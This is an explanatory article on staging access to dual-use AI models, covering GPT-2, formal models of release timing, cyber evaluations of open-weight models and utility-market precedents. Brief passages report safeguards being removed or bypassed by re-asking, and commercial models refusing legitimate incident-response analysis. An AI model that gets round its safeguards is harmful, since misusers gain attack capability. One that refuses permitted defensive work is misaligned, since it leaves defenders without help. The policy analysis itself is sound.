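# Releasing powerful AI models to different groups of users in stages

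## What a staged access regime is

A staged access regime is a published arrangement that gives different classes of users a capability at different times or on different conditions. In artificial intelligence, the capability is something a powerful model can do, such as finding security flaws in software. The early users are typically people the developer trusts to use it protectively, while everyone else waits or gets a restricted version. The window is the period in which one class has the capability and the next does not. The regime is worth having only if something useful happens during the window. For example, programmers might repair flaws before attackers can use the same tool to find them.

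AI developers have released models in stages since at least 2019. Staging differs from secrecy because the capability eventually reaches more people. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release decisions, applies this distinction to models that are safe enough to deploy but have dual-use capability, meaning that they serve both attack and defence. It concludes that, for these models, protection comes from "sequencing access rather than withholding it entirely".

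### Five choices

The designer of a staged access regime has to settle which capability to stage, which access classes to create, what conditions users must meet to enter each class, when each class gets access, and who decides. An access class is a group of users who get access at the same time and under the same conditions.

An invented example runs through all five. A developer has trained a general-purpose model that can find flaws in the code of industrial controllers (the small computers that open valves and run pumps) that would let an outsider take control of them. The developer needs to stage only this capability, so in January it opens the model to everyone with a filter that blocks this kind of work. Real developers have drawn a similar line. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, built on the same underlying model. Fable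 has safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

The access classes set the order in which users get the model. The fifteen firms that manufacture the controllers get it first because nobody else can write the repairs. Water and power companies are second because they have to install the repairs, and everyone with an ordinary account is third. Conditions also differ by class. A manufacturer must sign a contract, examine only its own products and let the developer log its requests. A water company must prove its identity and may search only equipment it operates. Ordinary users need no special approval, but the developer still refuses requests for working attack code.

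Manufacturers get access on 1 March, water and power companies on 1 June and the public on 1 December, so the first window lasts three months and the second six. The developer also publishes one condition, which is that the public date moves back once, by three months, if the water and power companies have installed fewer than four-fifths of the urgent repairs by 1 December. Everyone involved can plan around a rule like this, unlike a promise to open access "when it is safe".

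The last element is the admission authority, which decides which users enter an access class and when. In the example, the developer picks the manufacturers itself but passes applications from water companies to a national cybersecurity agency, because a firm that sells the model has a reason to favour its largest customers. In practice, developers have mostly kept this decision. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises earlier release proposals for leaving it with them and would have regulators administer the access tiers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already recommended that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, partly so that outside auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

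The choices constrain one another. If a manufacturer turned out to need nine months to repair a controller, the water companies would begin on 1 June to find security holes they could not close, and the developer would have to lengthen the window or narrow what the second class can do.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) divide the subject in a similar way in *Position Paper*. They ask which groups should have which styles of access (such as sampling a model's outputs or modifying it) to which aspects of a model (such as its code or training data), and under what circumstances. Their scheme does not treat dates or the identity of the decision-maker as separate elements, although they recommend that companies publish their criteria for widening access, rolling it back or refusing release. A staged regime needs to specify who decides, and it needs dates or published triggers so that people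 can tell how long the first group's privileged access will last.

### Three practices called "staged release"

The phrase "staged release" is older than the regimes of 2026, and people use it for at least three practices.

A developer may publish weaker versions first. Everyone receives a small model on the same day, and a larger one some months later.

A developer may instead give more users access to the same model over time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a survey of what AI companies disclose, quotes Google's description of a release that may start with internal testing, expand to trusted outside testers and then open to a small portion of its users. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 partners had access to an early version of Mythos in April 2026, and the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in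 June.

A developer may instead add functions over time while the users stay the same. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through a hosted web page. Seven months later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), OpenAI moved it to an application programming interface (API), which lets other software call the model.

A developer needs access classes only if it admits more users over time. If it instead publishes weaker versions first or adds functions gradually, the whole public can get each release at the same time. A weaker public version withholds the full capability from both defenders and attackers, which allows time for study and adaptation but gives nobody a head start. Early admission gives defenders a head start if the vetting keeps attackers out. Evidence that one practice worked is therefore weak evidence that another will, which matters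 because the best-documented early case mixed two of them.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that generates text by continuing whatever a user gives it. The model came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, explains that the company feared people would misuse the larger versions for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI therefore published the smallest version and held back the rest.

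| Date in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a basic tool for detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report, and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detection model and an updated report |

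OpenAI's first and last releases of GPT-2 were 264 days apart, according to the dates in Wikipedia's *GPT-2*. OpenAI wanted to use the intervals between releases to learn from each smaller model before releasing a larger one, and to give researchers and the public time to adjust.

The public stages of the GPT-2 release involved no access classes. The part of the release closest to a modern staged access regime was OpenAI's partnership with four research institutions: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. They studied GPT-2, including the full-size model before its release. Some partners signed a contract, some used a secure interface, and some may have done both. According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the contract, partners could not pass the model to third parties or use it commercially.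 They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submission, and OpenAI could refuse publication only on safety grounds.

OpenAI set the release dates less firmly. In August, it planned to release the largest version "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind. A team at Cornell, one of the partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million version to 6.72 for the 774-million version, but only to 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited this small final increase as a reason to release it. More worryingly, the Middlebury group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

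OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months. This is weak evidence that staging worked, because the company had been watching public forums and acknowledged that well-resourced groups such as state agencies are much harder to observe. In August OpenAI also said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model. Anyone who wanted to generate text at scale therefore had what later sections call an adequate substitute, meaning another model or route that gives a user the same capability for the purpose in question. By November other organisations had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. GPT-2 is useful as a test of procedure, but it provides much less evidence about whether a window of restricted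 access can protect anyone, because OpenAI never established that the largest version was dangerous.

### Structured access, the release gradient and differential access

OpenAI gave away the model itself at each stage of GPT-2's release. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) proposed an alternative in which the developer keeps the model and lets people use it only through a service the developer controls. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while preserving safe uses. This requires the developer to limit what users can do with the system and to prevent them from modifying it to get around those limits.

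Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report and later moved to the AI company Hugging Face, arranged the options on a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes outside audit and research easier but risk harder to control, while more closed release concentrates power in the few companies able to build such systems. The gradient lists staged release as a level of its own, although it describes a movement between levels. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) treated it as a movement, suggesting that a developer begin with research papers and the general architecture, then offer an API, and release the model itself last.

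Differential access means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The idea became prominent in 2025, in work on AI and cybersecurity. Structured access had mostly been about keeping out people who would misuse a model, and differential access added the question of which defenders should get access first.

### Hosted models and open weights

The most consequential step on Solaiman's gradient is from a hosted model to a downloadable one. When a developer hosts a model, the file containing its learned parameters, called weights, stays on computers the developer controls. Users send requests to those computers and receive only the model's answers. The developer can therefore see requests, limit their number, filter dangerous ones and close accounts. With open weights, anyone can download the file and run the model on their own machines, and the developer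 can't see what they do with it. Users can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the terms "open-weight" and "closed-weight" for the same distinction.

A developer can reverse a stage only while it hosts the model. If vetting fails or a new danger appears, it can cut off an access class, or the whole service, and reopen later. For example, notices on Anthropic's product page show that Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable to customers in 2026 and that Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations, once the US government had lifted export controls and given its approval. Kembery and colleagues point out that people can share downloaded copies worldwide and no one can retract them, so one mistaken release creates a risk everywhere and for an indefinite time.

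Even with a hosted model, withdrawing access only partly reverses the release. Closing an account stops further use, but the user keeps the answers already received, which in the controller example might include a list of unrepaired flaws. If a regime relies on withdrawing access to limit harm, its operators have to notice problems quickly.

Some developers let only approved people download the weights. Solaiman considers this gating an unreliable technical barrier because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor them, though she grants that it is still some obstacle. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. A developer can therefore reverse a hosted stage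 only if it has kept the weights secure, and it should treat a planned release of open weights as the final stage because it cannot correct the release afterwards.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

For several years after GPT-2, staging was largely a matter of principle, because it was hard to name a capability that a particular group needed first. Finding software flaws became such a capability. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting these flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These were the company's own claims, but they explain why it restricted access. A tool that finds flaws helps both defenders and attackers, and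 defenders need time to write, test and distribute a fix. Anthropic offered the model to a group of large technology and finance firms and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, with no plan for general release. A week later Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was starting its own limited rollout to vetted defenders. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI again gave a small number of approved customers first access to a successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

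Governments have longer experience of staging access in electricity and gas, where they opened markets to one class of customer at a time. Customers in each class became "eligible customers" with the legal right to choose a supplier. In some utility markets, governments also imposed structural separation, which bars the owner of the wires, pipes or telephone lines from owning a business that competes on them. These policies offer precedents for the order in which to admit users and for who should own the infrastructure, although they were not meant to keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

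## Deciding whether to stage access at all

Before deciding which groups get access and when, a developer whose model has a dangerous capability chooses among three broad options. It can permanently restrict the capability to people it approves. It can give defenders early access and release the capability to everyone later. Or it can release the capability to everyone at once. The second option is staged access, and its drawback is that everyone outside the first group goes without a useful tool until the general release.

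Restricting access to a model delays some groups more than others. An intelligence agency that can steal the model, or a criminal group that can rent a comparable one from abroad, loses little when one developer restricts access. A small hospital may have no other route to the same capability. People usually defend restriction by saying that delay gives defenders time to prepare, so the decision to restrict depends on which groups it delays. Two formal models from 2026 address this question.

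### Who loses time under a restriction

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies for a laboratory that has already built a dual-use model. Under controlled access, the laboratory hosts the model or admits users one by one. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model immediately and the public gets the weights later. Under the other two policies, the laboratory publishes the weights on the first day, with either default safeguards or almost none.

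Three groups matter in this comparison. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for an adequate substitute while access is restricted. Opportunistic adversaries act mainly when access is cheap and easy. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that would use the model to protect systems.

Commey gives sophisticated adversaries and defenders each a substitution rate, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that a group still without a substitute obtains one. The average wait is 1/λ. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Each rate is the sum of the rates for every route open to the group, including theft, leaks, independent development, a rival's release and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If two independent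 routes would each take about two years on average, a group with both open to it would wait about one year on average.

The next step is to measure how much use each group gets out of its substitute. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, which makes a year from now count for about 70% as much as today. A group that obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it has a discounted total of e^(−ρT)/ρ years of use. Because T is random, Commey averages over all the possible waits, which gives the group's expected access, A:

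A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group that had the capability from the first day would score 1/ρ, or about 2.86 with the illustrative values. Under restriction, adversaries score about 2.09 and defenders about 1.90. Restriction therefore deprives adversaries of 0.77 discounted years of use and defenders of 0.95, the reverse of its purpose. Commey calls this access inversion. It happens whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, because a group's score (A) always rises with the rate at which it finds substitutes (λ).

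The same reasoning applies to release on a fixed date. At the illustrative rates, adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year of restriction, and defenders have a 50% chance. Release adds more for the side more likely to lack a substitute, so here it would help defenders more, provided the capability is about equally useful to both sides. The result reverses in one of Commey's examples, where defenders find substitutes quickly (a rate of 1.5) and adversaries find them slowly (0.2). Release then adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

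### When release beats control

Access inversion is not enough to justify release, because release also empowers opportunists and, with open weights, cannot be undone. Commey therefore compares total welfare, meaning the benefits of a policy minus the harm it allows and minus any permanent loss. In a simplified version where harm grows in proportion to capability, the case for release gets steadily stronger as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, since control is then withholding less from them. The two policies break even when the adversaries' substitution rate reaches

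λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is a ratio of two amounts of harm. The numerator is how much more harm release would cause than control if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. The denominator is the total harm those adversaries would do if they had the capability from the first day. If θ is 0.75, the threshold is 1.05 a year, so release is better if sophisticated adversaries would need less than about eleven months, on average, to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, release is better only if they would need less than about four months.

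Sometimes there is no threshold. If casual misuse or the permanent loss is severe enough to push θ to one or above, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If the benefits of open access are large enough to push θ to zero or below, release is better even when adversaries have no substitute. Where a threshold exists, it usually falls as defenders become more productive together, for example because extra maintainers look after code that nobody else would check.

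"Release" in these formulas means open weights. If the last stage is a hosted service instead, much of the permanent loss that Commey counts against release would not apply, and users would miss some of the benefits that Commey attributes to open weights, such as privacy and local control. The formulas therefore fit a decision about publishing weights better than a programme like Anthropic's, where even the public version is hosted.

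### How the ranking depends on the assumptions

Commey then ran a fuller version in which large capability gaps cause disproportionate harm, and used it to rank the four policies, first at the illustrative values and then at 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the illustrative values | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
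| Safeguarded open weights at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

With the illustrative values in Commey's model, a window of staged access is slightly better than none, even though adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. The best length is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the model allowed.

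The shares in the last column are percentages of the points inside ranges that Commey chose, not probabilities, and they change a great deal with the ranges. Controlled access ranked first at 7.7% of points when Commey narrowed the ranges and at 32.3% when he widened them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. Of the window's 642 wins, 118 were near ties, with margins below 0.01, compared with a median winning margin of 0.227 across the whole scan.

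In this scan, the amount of casual misuse affected whether controlled access ranked first much more than the speed of adversary substitution did. Controlled access ranked first at 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and at 38.2% in the highest. For adversary substitution, its share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Its share also fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of wider access grew. Public argument about restriction is nevertheless mostly about whether serious attackers have substitutes.

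Commey always assumed that open weights bring larger general benefits than a defender-first window, and that a window brings larger benefits than control. The scan varied the size of these differences but not their order, which Commey calls the most consequential assumption in the model's structure. Someone who doubts that open weights bring the largest benefits should not rely much on the 43.6%.

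### A race between patches and exploits

Commey treats protection as a single event that happens after a random wait. *The Oracle's Gambit* breaks protection into steps, which makes it possible to examine what happens when both sides get the same model on the same day.

The game has a developer, a defender and an attacker, and runs for 48 one-week rounds. The developer moves first by choosing the length of a window during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has the previous generation. A window of zero is an ordinary public release, and an embargo leaves both sides with the previous generation.

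To protect users, the defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually over about nine weeks, based on the software sector's average repair time of 63 days. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. Once the patch ships, the attacker can also find the flaw by comparing the patched program with the old one. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines the chance that the step succeeds. An attacker with a working exploit can do damage every week, though the damage shrinks as users install the patch. The researchers solve the game backwards from the last week, working out each side's best move in every possible position.

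When the attacker and defender always have the same model, switching both from GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) to Claude Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's loss, measured in weeks of attacks on an unpatched flaw, hardly changes, from 13.79 to 13.22. *The Oracle's Gambit* compares this to a Red Queen's race, in which both sides run faster but neither gets ahead.

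The average times show how this happens. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. The table adds up the average time for each step, using the researchers' success rates, for a single flaw that the attacker finds independently.

| Model that both sides use | Attacker's average time to a working exploit | Defender's average time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
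| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

Both sides speed up, but the attacker speeds up more. The defender also has to wait the nine weeks that users take to install the patch, and a better model doesn't shorten that wait.

Early access changes the result because it slows only the attacker. With the defender on Mythos Preview and the attacker still on Opus 4.6, the defender's loss falls from 13.22 to 9.47 and the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26. After including a penalty for delay, the best early-access window for this release was 24 weeks, which improved the defender's result by 3.48 compared with immediate public release.

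### How much depends on a panel of language models

The weekly success rates behind these results are estimates; nobody has measured them. The researchers assigned five copies of GPT-5.1 different roles: a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat-intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each copy the same benchmark results and developers' reports on their own models, then had it estimate how often a given model would succeed at each step in a week.

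To test how much these estimates mattered, the researchers drew 150 random sets of rates for each change of model, based on how far the five copies disagreed. Early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the draws. This support is weaker than it sounds, because the copies were all the same language model reading the same evidence and could share a mistake that their disagreements would not reveal. The rates for writing and testing patches influenced the results most. Testing a patch in a real company involves maintenance schedules, old equipment and fear of outages, which coding benchmarks contain little information about.

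The panel's estimates also account for part of the attacker's lead that *The Oracle's Gambit* attributes to the defender's longer list of steps. At GPT-4o's rates, the defender on average ships a patch before the attacker has an exploit, despite having more steps to complete. The order reverses with later models because the panel thought exploit writing had improved much more than patching. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, its estimate for writing an exploit rose from 4% a week to 26%, while its estimate for testing a patch rose from 12% to 37%. If patching had improved as quickly as exploit writing, equal access would look better for defenders.

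The paper maintains that the estimates determine only the size of the benefit from early access, not whether there is one. This is true, but it follows almost automatically from the rules of the game, in which an attacker can never do better with a weaker model than with a stronger one. Keeping the new model from the attacker can therefore only help the defender. The finding that equal access may leave defenders no better off is more informative, and it does depend on the estimates.

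The game has a larger gap as a test of whether to stage access. In the game, the attacker stays exactly one generation behind until the window closes, and cannot steal the new model, rent it through an intermediary or download an equally good rival. Critics of staged access say real attackers can do these things.

### The objection that attackers have substitutes

R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that tiered access fails because attackers obtain comparable models anyway, while defenders who were not selected have to wait. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing in the online journal of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, accepts that restrictions may delay determined hackers but thinks they can also leave defenders at a disadvantage. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, goes further, judging it impractical to stop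 sophisticated users from misusing models, because they can turn to open ones.

R Street's main evidence comes from Aisle, a start-up that sells help with fixing software flaws. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code in which Mythos Preview had found a prominent flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. One small open model also worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised. These results weaken the case for staged access less than they seem to, because Aisle pointed the models at the relevant code, and much of the difficulty lies in finding that code in an entire operating system. Detecting a flaw is also different from exploiting it. In Commey's terms, a small open model might be an adequate substitute when the task is checking a suspicious piece of code, but not when it is breaking into a network.

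Some attackers have useful AI tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentioned recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It did not name the models used, so the attacks are not evidence that the attackers had models as capable as the restricted ones.

R Street also gives a reason to expect equal access to favour defenders. If a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank can run it on its own source code, which the attacker cannot see, and close each flaw permanently. This contradicts the result in *The Oracle's Gambit*, where both sides have the same chance of finding a flaw and users take nine weeks to install the repair. R Street's account suits a bank that wrote its own payment system, which it can search privately and repair in a day or two. *The Oracle's Gambit*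 suits a company whose program runs on millions of other people's computers, because attackers can study its patches while customers put off installing them. Early access therefore helps defenders most with widely distributed software, including most open-source software, whose code attackers can also read.

R Street counts about 200 organisations in Anthropic's programme, with a bias towards large and well-known firms, and rightly says that these are a tiny fraction of those with something to defend. But maintainers of shared software can use the model to protect people who have no access to it. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, according to *The Oracle's Gambit*, and everyone who updates Firefox benefits. Repairs like these don't secure a booking system that a hospital has patched together for itself. A defender-first window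 is therefore easier to justify when a few organisations can repair most of what is at risk than when each defender has to search its own systems.

Giving more organisations access may not help if too few skilled people are available to make repairs, because the organisations may find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a surge of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 and cited a newspaper report that emergency response teams were under strain.

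Williamson's strongest example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke into its systems during a security test. Commey adds that Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and that the commercial models it tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. Staff completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. This shows that safeguards can obstruct defenders in an emergency, and that an open model can be an adequate substitute for analysing an attack. It is a weak argument against access classes, because a class of verified incident responders with fewer safeguards would have solved the problem. Commey suggests either an emergency mode of that kind or a self-hosted model that the organisation has vetted in advance.

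### How far open models trail

Open-weight models are the easiest substitute to observe. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

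The four-month lag came from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, exploiting websites and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on these tasks. The seven-month lag came from longer simulated attacks, mainly The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considered the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also cautioned that the lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April.

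Later tests of other models have not shown the gap closing further. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models scored 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

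Kimi K3 came out about three months after Mythos Preview, so with a lag of four to seven months we would expect it to be well behind the frontier, as it is. A more recent estimate of the lag is slightly longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3's score on a cyber index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI matched what closed models had scored six to seven months earlier.

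A model's average score can obscure its early successes. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about the one success than the average.

Frontier models have also improved. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats, including that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.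 AISI had not yet run this test on other companies' models, so the result doesn't provide a new estimate of the lag. But a model that was an adequate substitute for the frontier in July may not be one now.

These measurements help test both formal models. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that the attacker stays at the level of Opus 4.6 for a 24-week window, which would have run from April 2026 into the autumn. The best open model was at about that level in June, and by late July Kimi K3 had passed it without reaching the level of Mythos Preview. For attackers who rely on open weights, the assumption was therefore roughly right at first and then became too optimistic. It remains untested for attackers who steal models or build their own.

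In Commey's model, an average wait of four to seven months would mean a substitution rate of about 1.7 to 3 a year, well above the illustrative 0.95. But defenders can download the same models, so their rate should rise too, not just the adversaries'. If both groups waited equally long, their access scores would be equal and the inversion would disappear. Restriction puts defenders at a relative disadvantage only if attackers obtain substitutes and put them to use faster. Attackers might be faster, since a criminal group doesn't need a legal department's approval, but Commey stresses that a gap between release dates does not measure how long either group takes.

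Restricting a dangerous capability may also lengthen the lag before open models match it. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's developer may have trained it on outputs from Anthropic's Claude models, and that it is weak at exploits because Anthropic's filters block that kind of answer. This is conjecture, but if it's correct, restriction delays attackers for longer than one would estimate from past releases.

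### The reply that casual misusers lack substitutes

Even if serious attackers such as state agencies all had substitutes, a restriction might still be worth having because it can prevent a good deal of harm from everyone else. Someone with a grudge and an ordinary account will not steal a model's weights or pay a broker for access. In Commey's model, such people have a substitution rate close to zero, so immediate release gives them almost the whole benefit of the new capability.

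The reply also explains why safeguards are useful even when experts can remove them. Commey finds that default safeguards improve an open release if the casual misuse they prevent outweighs the trouble they cause for legitimate users, after accounting for any other differences in benefits and permanent losses. To illustrate this, Commey assumes, without measurements, that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the protection defenders produce by 13%. Rescorla's judgement that safeguards on hosted models are "modestly effective" somewhat supports the general idea.

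AISI's tests suggest that the reply holds only for a limited time. A long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, cost an estimated $1.19 at the developer's advertised price, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers simply asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting offensive work. Some open models are still hard to run, and Kimi K3's developer recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised processors. But a casual misuser with some technical skill can already use cheap models that match the best closed models of several months ago.

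Casual misusers lack only the part of a capability that open models have not yet reached, such as reliably turning a browser flaw into control of someone's computer, and they lack it only until open models catch up. This temporary gap is a good reason to hold back a new capability for some months or to put filters on the public version, but a poor one for permanent control unless open models are unlikely to reach the same level.

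### A short decision procedure

A developer or government could take the decision in six steps.

1. Define the capability narrowly. "Cybersecurity" is too broad, because an open model may be an adequate substitute for spotting a flaw and not for exploiting it. If a filter can separate the dangerous part, release everything else.
2. List the groups that a restriction would affect: well-resourced attackers, casual misusers, the defenders who would get early access and the defenders who would not. For each group, estimate how many months it would need to find and start using an adequate substitute. Test current open models on the specific task before relying on a general figure such as four to seven months.
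3. Name the protective work that the first class would finish during the window, and who would benefit from it. In the controller example, fifteen manufacturers can repair equipment used by every water company, which is a strong case for early access. If each water company had to search software it had written itself, early access for a few firms would protect very little.
4. Stage access if the first class can put a substantial part of that protection in place before well-resourced attackers find a substitute. Early access can also be worthwhile if those attackers already have one, as long as casual misusers do not and the repairs would protect people from them.
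5. If early access would achieve little, compare immediate release with continued control. Where serious attackers already have the capability, control is justified only if the casual misuse and permanent losses it prevents are greater than the benefits that defenders and other users give up. Require a stronger case for publishing weights than for opening a hosted service.
6. Write down what would reopen the decision. Commey's list includes a new open-weight model from abroad, a large fall in the cost of running one, evidence that users are removing safeguards, and a failure by the first class to deliver the repairs it promised.

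## How electricity and gas markets were opened one customer class at a time

A developer that stages access to a model must decide the order in which users get it. Governments faced the same task on a much larger scale when they let electricity and gas customers choose a supplier, and they took up to sixteen years to complete it. They were not guarding against misuse, but their experience is useful for deciding the order because regulators recorded what went wrong when each new class of customers could choose.

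### What governments opened

Generators produce electricity, network companies carry it over high-voltage lines and local wires, and a supplier buys it, resells it and bills the customer. A second set of wires down every street would be wasteful, so governments kept the wires as a regulated monopoly and opened only the supplier's part to competition. Littlechild (2002) explains in *Competition in Retail Electricity Supply* that the supplier pays the network company to use its wires, usually at published charges that do not favour one supplier over another. A bakery in Leeds could therefore buy from a firm in London without any change to its wiring. Gas markets worked in the same way, with pipes in place of wires. Separate rules covered whether a network company could also own a supplier.

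Stephen Littlechild is the main source on the British case, but he is not neutral. In 1983 he proposed to the Treasury that all electricity customers should have a choice of supplier, and he was the electricity regulator from 1989 to 1998, when most of the opening took place.

### Why large users came first

The main reason for opening the markets in stages was metering. In England and Wales, a wholesale market called the Pool set a new price every half hour, so a supplier had to know how much each customer used in each half hour. An ordinary meter gives only a running total. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Competition at the Meter* (1996), the standard solution was a meter that recorded usage every half hour and sent in its readings daily.

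A meter like this pays for itself more easily at a large site. Customers above 100 kilowatts (kW), such as a large school or hospital, typically spent more than £12,000 a year on electricity, according to The CFO, a finance magazine. Modern Power Systems, a trade journal, put the average household bill at £275 a year. A 10% saving would be worth at least £1,200 a year to the school and £27.50 to the household, before the cost of a meter.

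Large users could also bargain. Littlechild describes how they forecast their consumption across several plants, commissioned market research and formed buying groups. The first British stage covered only about 5,000 sites, including steel, concrete and chemical works, so staff could deal with problems one site at a time.

This order was convenient but not essential. California skipped the sequence and gave customers of every size a choice of supplier in 1998.

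### Five opening schedules

Most of the schedules below start with the largest users and end with households. Maximum demand is the highest rate at which a site draws power, and a megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW.

| Market | Date | Who could choose a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Great Britain | April 1990 | Sites with a maximum demand above 1 MW |
| | April 1994 | Sites above 100 kW |
| | September 1998 to May 1999 | Everyone |
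| Gas, Great Britain | 1986 | Customers using more than 25,000 therms a year |
| | 1992 | Customers using more than 2,500 therms a year |
| | 1996 to 1998 | Everyone |
| Electricity, European Union | 1999, 2000 and 2003 | A rising share of each national market |
| | July 2004 | All customers except households |
| | July 2007 | Everyone |
| Electricity, Japan | March 2000 | Sites of 2,000 kW or more |
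| | April 2004 | Sites of 500 kW or more |
| | April 2005 | Sites of 50 kW or more |
| | April 2016 | Everyone |
| Water, England | April 2017 | Businesses and other non-household customers |

The British electricity dates appear in OFFER's *A Review of the Development of Competition in the Designated Electricity Market* (1999), a progress report by the regulator. (OFFER later merged with the gas regulator to form Ofgem.)

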